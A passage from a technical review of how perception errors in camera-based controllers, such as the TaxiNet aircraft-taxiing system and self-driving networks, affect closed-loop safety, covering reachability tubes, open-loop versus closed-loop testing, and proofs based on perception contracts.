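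3. Give each state a margin $l(x) = 10 - |p|$, where $p$ is the cross-track error in metres. The margin is the distance left to the limit, and it is negative beyond it.
4. Work backwards in time to find the smallest margin on the path from each state.
5. Collect all states for which this smallest margin is zero or less. They form the tube.

In discrete form, with $x'$ for the state that follows $x$ according to the table, the fourth step is

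$$V_k(x) = \min\big(l(x),\; V_{k+1}(x')\big)$$

At the end of the time considered, $V$ equals the margin $l$. An aircraft 8 m from the centreline has a margin of 2 m, but if its path later takes it as far as 10.5 m, $V$ is −0.5 m and its starting state is unsafe. Chakraborty and Bansal solved the continuous version of this equation numerically on the grid.

The calculation is efficient because one image of a state serves every path through it. It is still an approximation and does not prove safety, because a marking that misleads the network only in a range narrower than the grid spacing can go unnoticed. The tube also covers only a short time. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used the same grid size to train a failure monitor and looked 8 seconds ahead, during which the aircraft rolls 40 m.

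### Errors near the runway edge

Chakraborty and Bansal compared the tube with a map of the network's errors 160 m down the runway. The errors were largest, and the tube extended furthest into the runway, where the aircraft was near an edge and pointed away from the centre.

Some of these starts would be unsafe even with perfect perception. By TaxiNet's equations, an aircraft that is 9 m from the centreline and pointing 20° outwards crosses the 10 m limit in less than a second, before the steering can turn it back. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore also computed a tube for perfect perception. It lies entirely inside the actual tube, and the states found only in the actual tube are unsafe because of the network.

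The tube for perfect perception is symmetrical about the centreline, but the actual tube is larger on the right. The camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from that side.

However, the error map is only a rough guide to danger. Gupta and colleagues marked every state where the network's error exceeded a threshold and compared these states with the tube. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states with large errors and ended up off it from some with small errors. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch.

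One reason is that the map describes only the first image of a run, while the outcome also depends on later images. The direction of an error matters too. If an aircraft is 8 m to the right, a network estimate of 10 m makes the controller steer back harder than necessary, while an estimate of 6 m makes it steer back too weakly. Both errors are 2 m, but near the edge only the second adds to the danger.

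Comparing several networks did not identify the unsafe states either. Gupta and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different starting weights. Agreement between networks is weak evidence that they are right, because in some states all five agreed on a wrong estimate. In other states, near the middle of the range, they disagreed although the aircraft was safe.

### A side marking taken for the centreline

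In morning light, the set of starting states that led to failure was unusually large 110 m down the runway, especially on the right-hand side. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these states and examined the images along the way. The network misidentified a marking on the runway's side strip as the centreline, and the controller steered the aircraft towards it and off the runway.

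To check whether the marking was the cause, they covered it in the images with a runway-coloured patch. The aircraft then completed its task from the same start. It also did so at 9 pm without a patch, because the marking was too dark to see.

The marking from the morning image was also pasted into the night image at different brightnesses. The dimmer the marking was, the smaller the error in the estimated cross-track position. The rest of the image did not change, so the visibility of the marking explains why this start was safe at night and unsafe in the morning.

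Light had the opposite effect near the left edge, 190 m down the runway. The aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning, when the centreline was clearly visible, but rolled off at night, when the network could not detect the centreline. Darkness can therefore help or harm, depending on which marking it hides.

### Whether the aircraft stays in the wrong place

Both studies show that perception errors at particular poses, markings or times of day steer the aircraft into danger, but neither shows an aircraft staying indefinitely where perception is wrong. The run with the side marking ended off the runway, and the study does not establish whether the aircraft would have settled anywhere.

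The tube cannot reveal a false equilibrium on the runway. An aircraft that settled 6 m from the centreline would never cross the 10 m limit, so its starting state would count as safe. Katz and colleagues avoid this problem by checking both that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which is all the tube covers, and that the controller guides it towards the centre.

Fremont and colleagues' relaxed requirement was that the aircraft reach the centreline and stay there. In 35.7% of runs, the aircraft failed this requirement but stayed on the runway. Slow steering does not explain these failures, because every aircraft reached the centreline within 10 seconds when the controller was given true positions. Some aircraft may have held a wrong line, but others may have reached the centreline and strayed again, or swung from side to side. The published scores do not distinguish these cases, and 30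 seconds is too short to show that an aircraft would stay on a wrong line permanently.

The aircraft's forward motion also limits how long some errors last. A short marking can divert the aircraft, but it drops out of view once the aircraft passes it, so the aircraft does not stay on a wrong line for long. A marking that runs alongside the runway, or the aircraft's own shadow, could keep it there longer.

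### The cost of finding failures

Chakraborty and Bansal needed about 6.5 hours to compute the tube and pick out the failures, and most of that time was spent rendering images and running the network. They estimated that simulating a run from every state on the grid would take 67.5 days. At 6 seconds per run, that is nearly a million runs, although the paper's text mentions only about 100,000 states.

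This comparison applies to a complete map, but finding a single example takes much less time. Random search needed 145 runs on average to find one failure caused by the side marking, or about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run, so in 6.5 hours it would find about 27. The tester would still have to pick these out from the other failed runs, and would not know how far the unsafe region extends. The tube shows its extent directly, and comparing the morning and night tubes led the researchers to the effects of light.

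### More kinds of light, and retraining on the tube

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a second neural network that estimates the smallest margin over the next 10 seconds for any state, for morning, evening or night, and for clear or overcast skies. The calculation took about 15 hours, compared with about 19 on a grid. The saving should grow as more conditions are added, because each one multiplies the size of a grid.

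Clouds made little difference to the tube. The system shrinks and averages each image before the network processes it, which removes much of the difference between clear and overcast skies. The aircraft's shadow, visible in the evening images, did not matter much either.

This does not contradict the earlier shadow test. Fremont and colleagues followed the shadow across the image through a whole afternoon, while the tube covers a single evening setting. They also counted any lasting deviation beyond 1.5 m as a failure. The tube includes only departures from the runway, so a shadow that moved the aircraft 3 m to one side would fail their test without enlarging the tube. The two studies also used different versions of the network.

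Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet on the original training images plus images from states inside the tube. They repeated the new images to give them enough weight. The tube's volume shrank by 20%, and the average perception error over 125 random runs fell by 10% on a runway that the new images did not cover. However, the retrained system did worse than the original from some states on that runway, and a second runway merging from the right still misled it.

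### Models that redraw the error at every step

Other researchers have replaced the simulated camera with a simpler model so that a computer can analyse the whole loop. Akinwande and colleagues generate the images with a small neural network. Their smallest taxiing model has 50,000 parameters and reproduces unseen simulator images slightly more accurately than an earlier generator with 2.76 million. The generated images are not guaranteed to match those of a real camera, so a proof might not cover a misleading marking that the model fails to reproduce.

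Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace both the camera and the network with a table of how often each true position leads to each estimate. They obtained the frequencies from 11,108 images that Boeing supplied:

| True position | Images | Estimated correctly | Estimated as centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 25.4% | 38.2% |
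| Left | 2,693 | 36.8% | 62.7% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| Right | 3,304 | 65.8% | 33.9% |
| Far right | 629 | 35.6% | 24.0% |

The network almost never confused left with right, but it often classified an off-centre aircraft as centred, which weakens or removes the steering correction. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that its training images came mainly from runs along the centreline.

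The model then simulates the aircraft's movement and draws a new estimate from the table at every step, so it treats systematic errors as random. For an aircraft on the left, the chance of ten "centre" estimates in a row is 0.627 to the power of 10, or about 0.9%. If a shadow caused the error, one wrong estimate would be much more likely to be followed by others, and the aircraft could go uncorrected for far longer than the model predicts.

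In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured how much light matters. They divided the images into bright and dark groups and made a separate table for each. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that it starts centred and straight.

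In the worst case, this probability was 3.0% if the light stayed bright and 55.1% if it stayed dark. When the model chose bright or dark afresh at every step, in the proportions of the original images, it was 30.7%. This is close to the average for an airport where half the runs take place in the dark, but ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Even the separate tables redraw the error at every step, so they account for light that lasts but not for a marking or shadow that causes the same error in successive images.

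## What open-loop perception tests reveal and miss

Most published accuracy figures for perception networks come from open-loop tests. What they imply about a running system depends on how well the test images cover the states the system will visit and how the controller responds to perception errors.

### What ten images can rule out

Suppose ten test images come from one region and the network makes no error on any of them. If its true failure rate there is $p$ and the images are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

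$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

The network could therefore fail on up to 26% of images from the region. If a vehicle spent 40% of its time there, as in the earlier example, this would add more than 10 percentage points to its overall error rate. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent images without a failure. Consecutive frames from one video are not independent, so each provides much less evidence.

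Reweighting can give a useful, if imprecise, estimate from a few images of the poor-perception region, but it cannot make up for having none. With only 10 of 1,000 test images from that region, the reweighted estimate of 36.6% in the earlier example has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the unweighted score.

Without images from the region, there is no measured error to reweight. Software may still return an overall error rate by rescaling the weights of the other images to add up to one, but that rate is valid only if the network is as reliable in the missing region as elsewhere. If the error rate is 1% elsewhere and the system spends 40% of its time in the region, the true overall rate could be anything from 0.6% to 40.6%.

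### Small steering errors that take a car out of its lane

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, ran open-loop and closed-loop tests, which they call offline and online, on the same simulated driving scenarios. The networks, from a public competition run by the online school Udacity, turn camera images directly into steering angles, so they combine perception and control. In the offline test, the simulator produced images with the correct steering angle for the road, and the researchers compared the network's angle with the correct one. In the online test, the network steered the car.

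A network failed a scenario offline if its average error was 2.5° or more, and online if the car strayed about 1 m or more from the centre of its lane. The offline and online verdicts differed in 44% of the 50 scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. Whenever they differed, the network had passed offline and failed online.

The follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), used three networks and 90 scenarios. The verdicts differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of cases. Added together, the results for the three networks are:

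| Average offline error | Car stayed within about 1 m | Car strayed further |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5° | 44 | 150 |
| 2.5° or more | 2 | 74 |

The offline test was more optimistic in 150 of the 152 disagreements. The two exceptions were very close to both thresholds, and the car stayed within the limit in those cases only because the road was short.

A large offline error reliably predicted that the car would stray, which it did in 74 of 76 such cases. But passing the offline test gave little reassurance, because the car still strayed in 77% of the cases that passed, compared with 83% of all cases. These exact figures are hard to apply to better networks because the overall failure rate was so high. The competition's test images showed only sunny weather, while the scenarios also included rain, snow and fog.

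In one scenario, the steering error was below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating. A constant steering error keeps turning the car, so its sideways offset at first grows with the square of time. At 30 km/h, an uncorrected error of 1° at the front wheels moves a car with 2.7 m between its axles about 1.6 m sideways in 2.7 seconds. Errors of the same size that alternate between left and right would largely cancel, but their average absolute error would be the same.

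The choice of threshold may explain part of the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5° because an error of that size takes a car 1 m off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is true of a car driving in a straight line 2.5° off its course. If the angles refer to the front wheels, the car would keep turning and drift further, so the offline test was lenient. But they report that halving the threshold did not change their conclusion. They also calculated the rank correlation between offline error and distance from the lane centre, which needs no threshold. It was below 0.5 for all three networks, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same order).

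They then looked for conditions under which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right 71% of the time. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests usually disagreed about the network called Autumn. The tests agreed somewhat more often than not about Chauffeur, which steers so badly on curves that both tend to reveal it.

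Ul Haq and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues that also found a weak correlation between offline and closed-loop results, but improved it by adding test images from cameras turned 30° to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has turned away from its course. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker correlation in simulation than earlier studies had reported. Its measure of the network's uncertainty, meant to pick out situations likely to cause closed-loop errors, improved the correlation by more than 13% over previous offline metrics.

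### Replay as a guide to closed-loop tracking

Open-loop tests can do much better when perception feeds a separate controller. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (Raghavan and Singh, 2026) simulates a wheeled robot that follows a figure-of-eight path. The robot estimates its position from biased motion sensors and occasional measurements of the distance and direction to known landmarks.

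They compared six estimators. One uses only the motion sensors (dead reckoning), and another is a Kalman filter that also uses the landmarks. In the other four, a neural network with memory corrects the output of one of these two. The 24 sensing conditions differed in the number of landmarks, the noise in the distance measurements, the gyroscope bias and the length of periods without landmarks.

In the open-loop test, all six estimators processed the same recorded runs. In the closed-loop test, each estimator supplied the position that the robot used to steer. Across the 144 combinations of estimator and condition, the rank correlation between open-loop position error and closed-loop cross-track error was 0.923. But in 5 of the 24 conditions, the estimator with the lowest open-loop error did not have the lowest cross-track error. Choosing it in those conditions added only about 2.4 cm of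 cross-track error on average.

Replay can also rank estimators correctly but mislead about how much they differ. Under normal sensing, it ranked all six estimators correctly. One network had a replay error of 0.33 m, 78% lower than dead reckoning's 1.50 m. In the loop, its cross-track error was 0.91 m, only 13% lower than dead reckoning's 1.05 m. The two measures are not identical, but an engineer who relied on the replay result would have expected a much larger improvement. Similarly, Malili's robot-arm policies were resistant to false readings on recorded data but lost most of that resistance when they controlled the arm.

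Raghavan and Singh also ran an open-loop test that withheld all landmark measurements for 20 steps, or two seconds, and measured how far each estimate drifted. The test's correlation with closed-loop tracking was only 0.774, and it identified the wrong estimator as best in 18 of 24 conditions, even though it let errors build up as they can in real use.

The rollout did worse because the running robot usually receives landmark measurements that correct the drift. An estimator that drifts quickly but makes good use of the next landmark does badly in the rollout but well in the loop. To check that the length of the prediction was not the cause, Raghavan and Singh varied it separately from landmark availability. Over 80 steps, the correlation was 0.90 when landmarks were available at every step and 0.32 when they were not. Over 5 steps, it was at least 0.90 either way, because the estimates had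 little time to drift.

The success of replay also depended on the controller. When Raghavan and Singh used a version of the controller that follows a timetable along the path, the correlation for replay fell to 0.853. Replay picked the wrong estimator in 18 of 24 conditions, compared with 15 for the rollout without landmarks. They recorded the replayed runs with the new controller too, so recordings from the old controller cannot explain the drop.

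A further test added the controller to the rollout, so the predicted position determined the next steering command, but the estimator still received no landmark measurements. The correlation was 0.743, the lowest of the four tests compared using this controller, and the test selected the wrong estimator in 20 conditions. A test that includes feedback from the controller can therefore still be misleading if it leaves out the measurements the real robot would receive.

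### Errors of the same size with different consequences

Perception errors of the same average size can affect a controller differently. Raghavan and Singh gave a controller the true position and heading plus artificial errors. Five error sequences had the same root-mean-square position error, 0.30 m. A rapidly alternating error led to a tracking error of 0.25 m, while a displacement that persisted after a gap in sensing led to 0.64 m. An error in heading alone led to 0.29 m. A single figure for position error omits heading errors and combines systematic errors with random ones, although the systematic ones usually do more damage.

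Some metrics therefore weight perception errors by their likely consequences. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) measures how much object-detection errors change a planner's output. In generated scenes where this metric and standard ones disagreed, people agreed with the new metric 79% of the time.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. If perception reports an object that does not exist, the required braking is

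$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,t_r)}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car approaches the phantom object, $R$ the distance to it and $t_r$ the reaction time of 0.3 s. At 15 m/s, a stationary phantom 50 m ahead requires braking at about 2.5 m/s², and one 30 m ahead about 4.4 m/s². The metric multiplies the average braking by the phantom's duration. In one recorded scene, a phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required only 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s of lost speed. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds and scored 9.5 m/s. For a missed object, the metric is the hardest braking required at any moment.

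On two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. On one dataset, the weighting also reversed the ranking of two perception systems. AB3DMOT reported fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms required about 50% more braking in total.

These metrics are still open-loop, so they can produce impossible values. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s of lost speed, several times what any car on those roads could lose. The recorded car did not react to the phantom, so the calculation kept adding braking for as long as the phantom lasted. A car that reacted would have slowed or stopped, and its later images would have been different.

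The method also overstates some dangers because it ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were to the side of the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the method for selecting errors to examine more closely and say it does not replace closed-loop tests.

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran 16 object detectors in a complete driving system in the simulator CARLA to compare metrics with driving performance. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also accounts for errors in an object's position, size and speed, predicted driving performance better than average precision, the usual measure of detection. They also warn against relying only on metrics that use a planner.

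### Tests of driving plans

Much of the recent debate about open-loop tests concerns systems that turn sensor data into a planned path, so the scores reflect perception and planning together. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA.

The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the planned path and the one a human driver took. If this score predicted good driving, smaller distances would go with higher Bench2Drive scores, and the rank correlation would be close to −1. For seven systems, Wang and colleagues report −0.36, which is not statistically significant, while the values in their table give about −0.14. With only seven systems, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.79 to be significant, so the result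 does not rule out a moderate relationship. But UniAD, the system with the smallest distance, had the second-lowest driving score.

Distance from the human's path is a poor measure partly because a different path can be just as safe. It can also reward systems that ignore their surroundings. Wang and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which a simple network achieved top open-loop results from the car's own speed and acceleration. The network had no information about the scene, so its results did not measure perception.

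NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, scores a four-second plan by its consequences in a recorded scene:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}+5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. A plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero overall. For eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive score was 0.90. Progress alone correlated at 0.83 and avoiding collisions at only 0.45, probably because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions.

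The correlations of −0.36 and 0.90 come from different sets of systems and different versions of the Bench2Drive scoring rules, so they are only roughly comparable. The systems also differ in sensors, network size and training data. In NAVSIM, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does, so a lane change that would force another driver to brake can look harmless.

The SafeDrive system ranked third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive, although it had the best results for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower rank in Bench2Drive to closed-loop penalties for slow driving. Their explanation is doubtful because they also say that the version of the rules used for these eight systems reports slow driving separately and allows more time.

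### What open-loop tests do well

Open-loop tests are quick to run because they need only stored images and a network. By contrast, simulating a single scenario took up to 20 to 30 minutes in Ul Haq and colleagues' experiments. Open-loop tests are also repeatable, whereas the same system's score on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive can vary by about 5 points between runs, according to Wang and colleagues. That variation is larger than the gap between some systems ranked next to each other in their comparison.

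Recorded tests can also use real images, whereas most closed-loop tests run in simulators. Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated scenarios with stretches of real driving that required similar steering. For Chauffeur, the average errors on the two kinds of images differed by more than 2.5° in a third of the pairs, and the error was always larger on the simulated images. Some closed-loop failures may therefore result from unrealistic images. Closed-loop scoring also has weaknesses. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether the comfort thresholds that Bench2Drive shares with open-loop benchmarks still measure what they should when the system controls the car.

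A fixed image is often better than a complete run for locating a fault. An engineer can change one detail and measure the effect on the network's output, as Chakraborty and Bansal did when they pasted a bright runway marking into a night image. In a closed loop, the same change would alter the vehicle's path and every later image. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likens open-loop tests to the unit tests that programmers run on single parts of a program, and describes them as useful for finding badly trained networks. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), practitioners report using them similarly, to check components such as perception before testing the whole system in a closed loop.

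Ul Haq and colleagues consider offline tests sufficient for a network that only warns the driver. This holds as long as the driver's reactions to the warnings have little effect on what the camera records next.

Open-loop results can also predict closed-loop results well under matched conditions. Replay predicted them well with the first controller in Raghavan and Singh's experiment. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the robotaxi company Waymo, in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both followed regular curves as networks of one design got larger. Open-loop scores are therefore more reliable for comparing successive versions of one network, with the same controller and sensors, than for comparing unrelated systems.

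### What a test report should state

A useful test report gives errors separately for each region of states, together with the number of independent images and the share of time the system is expected to spend there. In this invented example for a taxiing aircraft, the limits are the highest error rates compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

| Region | Images | Errors | Upper limit on error rate | Expected share of time | Largest contribution to overall rate |
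|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centreline | 900 | 9 | 1.7% | 90% | 1.6% |
| Near the edge | 10 | 0 | 26% | 8% | 2.1% |
| Runway intersection | 0 | – | 100% | 2% | 2.0% |

The test found 9 errors in 910 images overall, or about 1%. But the error rate in use could be as high as 5.6%, and most of that comes from the two regions where the test found no errors. The engineer would learn more from ten more images from the intersection than from another thousand from near the centreline. We can be at least 90% confident that both measured limits hold at once, provided the images within each region resemble those the aircraft will encounter there.

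For each region, the report should also give the average error with its sign, the scatter around that average and the largest error found. The average error indicates where the controller might settle, and an error in only one state can hold a system there.

A report on an open-loop perception test should name the policy that collected the images, because that policy determined which states appear in them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that papers on driving systems also report the controller, the source and filtering of the training data, any safety mechanism that can override the planner, and the number of random seeds.

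Engineers have to get the expected shares of time from closed-loop runs, in a simulator or under supervision, and these shares become outdated when perception or the controller changes. A new controller can also make replay a poorer guide, as it did in Raghavan and Singh's experiment. Engineers should therefore repeat the closed-loop runs after any change of controller, even if the perception network and its open-loop score are the same.

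## Proving safety when perception error varies with the state

A test estimates how often perception is wrong, but a safety proof must rule out every path on which an error could lead to an accident, including paths through states that a test would rarely sample. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which perception is wrong at only one point inside the tested range, yet the system still goes out of control.

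### One bad point

Take a system with one state variable that grows by 20% per step if nothing acts on it:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = x^{\text{ref}}_k - 1.2\,\hat x_k$$

Here $\hat x_k$ is the perceived state and $x^{\text{ref}}_k$ is a reference signal that sets where the system should go. If perception is correct, the controller cancels the growth and the next state equals the reference.

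Suppose engineers have tested perception between −1 and 1. It is correct everywhere in between except at 0.5, where it outputs 0. It also outputs 0 at −1 and 1 and everywhere beyond them. The system starts at 0 and receives the references 0.5, 0.4 and then 0:

| Step | Reference | State with correct perception | State with the bad point | Perceived state with the bad point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
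| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |

At step 1 the controller should subtract 0.6 but subtracts nothing. The state becomes 1, where perception fails again, and from then on nothing opposes the growth. The state is $1.2^{k-2}$ at step $k$, or about 27 at step 20. The paper gives the state as $a^{k-1}\bar x$, with $a$ = 1.2 and $\bar x$ = 0.5, which would make it 0.6 at step 2 instead of 1. Substituting the paper's reference signal gives $a^{k-2}r$, where $r$ = 1 is the edge of the tested range. The mistake does not change the conclusion, because both expressions grow without limit.

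The average error over the tested range is zero because the error occurs only at a single point, which has no width. Even if the bad stretch were 1 mm wide in a 2 m range, the average error would be only 0.25 mm. So a limit on the average error, however strict, cannot support a proof of safety.

The example is contrived because the reference steers the system exactly onto the bad point. It also requires a system that is unstable by itself. If the growth factor were 1 and the gain and references were adjusted to match, the state would reach 1 and stay there, as it would at a false equilibrium. With a factor of 0.9, the state would drift back to where perception works and recover.

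### A bound at every point

Dean and Recht therefore bound the error at every point of a region. Their perception method is simple enough to analyse. For a new image, it averages the recorded positions of all training images that look similar. A second, noisy sensor, available only during training, supplies those positions. With high probability, the error for a given image is at most

$$\gamma L + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s}}\sqrt{\log\!\big(p^2\sqrt{s}/\delta\big)}$$

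The bandwidth $\gamma$ is how much two images may differ and still count as similar, and $L$ limits how far apart two positions can be for a given difference between their images. The training sensor's noise never exceeds $\sigma$, $s$ is the weighted number of similar training images, $p$ is the number of state quantities that affect the image, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term arises because similar images come from slightly different positions, and the second is the sensor noise left after averaging. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the first term but leaves fewer images to average. A finite $L$ rules out distant places that look the same, so the theory would not cover a runway with two identical stretches.

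The bound is useful only if every image has enough neighbours. To ensure this, the training procedure picks target points uniformly at random from a region somewhat larger than the one to be certified, drives the system to each point using the training sensor, and records an image there. A single error limit $\varepsilon$ then holds for all images taken inside the certified region.

The controller must then keep the system inside that region. If the state stays within $r_{\max}$ of the origin under perfect perception, and a perception error of at most $\varepsilon$ can displace it by at most $S\varepsilon$, it stays within $r$ as long as

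$$r_{\max} + S\varepsilon \le r$$

In the example, $r_{\max}$ is 0.5, $S$ is 1.2 and $r$ is 1, so the system can tolerate errors up to about 0.42. The error at the bad point is 0.5, which is over that limit. A network with an error of 0.4 at every point would have a far worse average error, yet the state would never exceed 0.98.

Such a bound takes a lot of data. In Dean and Recht's main result, the extra control cost caused by imperfect perception shrinks with the number of samples $T$ as $T^{-1/(p+4)}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, where $p$ is the number of quantities being estimated. Halving that extra cost takes $2^{p+4}$ times as many samples, which is 64 times as many for two quantities, such as TaxiNet's cross-track and heading errors, and 1,024 times as many for the six that describe a freely moving camera. These are upper bounds for one method, and other methods may need less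 data.

In simulations, a drone and a car failed when they reached states that their training images did not cover well. The drone learned from images taken along circles with radii of 35 to 45 m. It followed an ellipse with half-widths of 38 and 40 m well. On an ellipse with half-widths of 32 and 40 m, it left the sampled region, its errors grew and it lost control. It did not recover even when perception briefly worked again. The car failed even though its path lay among well-sampled positions, because the training images did not cover enough headings. A mapping method that adds new images to its database as the car drives kept the car on course.

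### How an invariant set resolves the circularity

The argument seems circular. The error limit holds only inside the region, but the system stays inside the region only if the error limit holds. Induction over time resolves this. Suppose a set $R$ of states meets three conditions:

1. The system starts in $R$.
2. At every state in $R$, the perception error is within its limit.
3. From every state in $R$, and for every error within the limit, the next state is also in $R$.

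The system is in $R$ at step 0. If it is in $R$ at step $k$, the error at that step is within its limit by condition 2, so the system is in $R$ at step $k+1$ by condition 3. The argument is not circular, because it uses the error limit only at states already known to be in $R$. $R$ is therefore invariant under every permitted sequence of errors, including one that repeats the same error forever.

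The vehicle in the earlier example has a gain of 0.5 and a false equilibrium 6 m off its line. The stretch from −3 m to 3 m, where perception is perfect, is invariant even if wind pushes the vehicle by up to 1.5 m per step. By the same reasoning, the stretch from 5 m to 7 m, around the false equilibrium, is invariant without wind, so a vehicle that starts at 5.5 m never gets back to its line. As with the backward reachable tube, a proof that the vehicle stays on the road does not show that it reaches its line.

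A robot that plans a new path for each task may have no single suitable set. In *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) surround each planned path with a tube containing every state the robot could reach while following it. For example, if the controller shrinks deviations at a rate of 0.5 per second and errors push the robot away at no more than 0.1 m/s, the deviation settles at 0.2 m or less. The planner accepts only paths whose tube avoids all obstacles and lies inside a "trusted domain" near the training data, where the error limit holds with high probability. In simulations with a car, a drone and a robot arm, planners that ignored this domain or the estimation error could be unsafe.

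### Perception contracts

A perception contract separates what a proof needs from the network from what it needs from the rest of the system. For each state $x$, the contract $M(x)$ is the set of outputs that perception may give there. In the definition that Miao and colleagues use, a contract for an invariant set $R$ and a range $W$ of outside conditions must satisfy

$$\text{conformance:}\quad \mathrm{net}(S(x,w)) \in M(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ w \in W$$

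$$\text{correctness:}\quad f(x, h(y)) \in R \quad \text{for all } x \in R,\ y \in M(x)$$

with $S$ for the camera, $h$ for the controller and $f$ for the physics, as before. Correctness involves no images, so engineers can prove it with standard tools for control systems. Conformance involves no motion, so they can check it on images.

For the vehicle with a gain of 0.5, the loosest contract that keeps it within 3 m of its line permits any output between $2x-6$ and $2x+6$. On the line, the network may output anything from −6 m to 6 m. At 3 m to the right, it may output anything from 0 to 12 m, since a negative output would steer the vehicle further out. A single accuracy figure cannot express this contract, because the permitted error depends on the vehicle's position and the direction of the error.

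In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) use a slightly different definition, in which the outputs must conform on a set that contains every state the real system reaches. A crude set is enough, which avoids a circularity they acknowledge, that finding those states seems to require knowing how perception behaves. For example, an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s cannot get more than 40 m from its starting point in 8 seconds, whatever the network outputs. If the outputs conform everywhere within those 40 m, the contract may prove that the aircraft stays within a few metres of the centreline.

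Their algorithm learns a contract from labelled samples. It fits the centre of $M(x)$ by ordinary regression, which captures the systematic error, and then chooses a radius large enough to contain a desired share of the outputs. Their formula requires about 23,000 samples to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence. The formula applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it uses to estimate the share, so a separate test set would be safer.

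They applied the method to a prototype that lands an aircraft by camera from 2,300 m away, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. If the proof fails, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions until the proof succeeds or a counterexample is found. For both systems, the algorithm found lighting or visibility conditions under which it could prove safety. It can also identify conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun.

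The proof's weak point is its requirement that every perception output conform to the contract. Samples can show only that most outputs do, and the share depends on which states the engineers sample. The few outputs that break the contract may all come from one region where the vehicle spends a lot of time. Miao and colleagues used contracts in reverse on simulated cars with cruise control, inferring from each output the states that could have produced it. The controller then acted on the most dangerous of those states. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had failed. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the contract, which was learned from data, did not always hold.

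### Separate error limits for separate regions

Setting separate error limits for different states can allow a much stronger proof than using a single limit for all of them. Suppose a vehicle starts on its line and corrects part of its perceived offset at each step. The perception error is at most 0.2 m when the vehicle is within 3 m of the line, and at most 3 m when the vehicle is farther away. Separate limits are enough to prove that the vehicle stays within 0.2 m of the line and so never enters the region of poor perception, whereas a single limit of 3 m is only enough to prove that it stays within 3 m.

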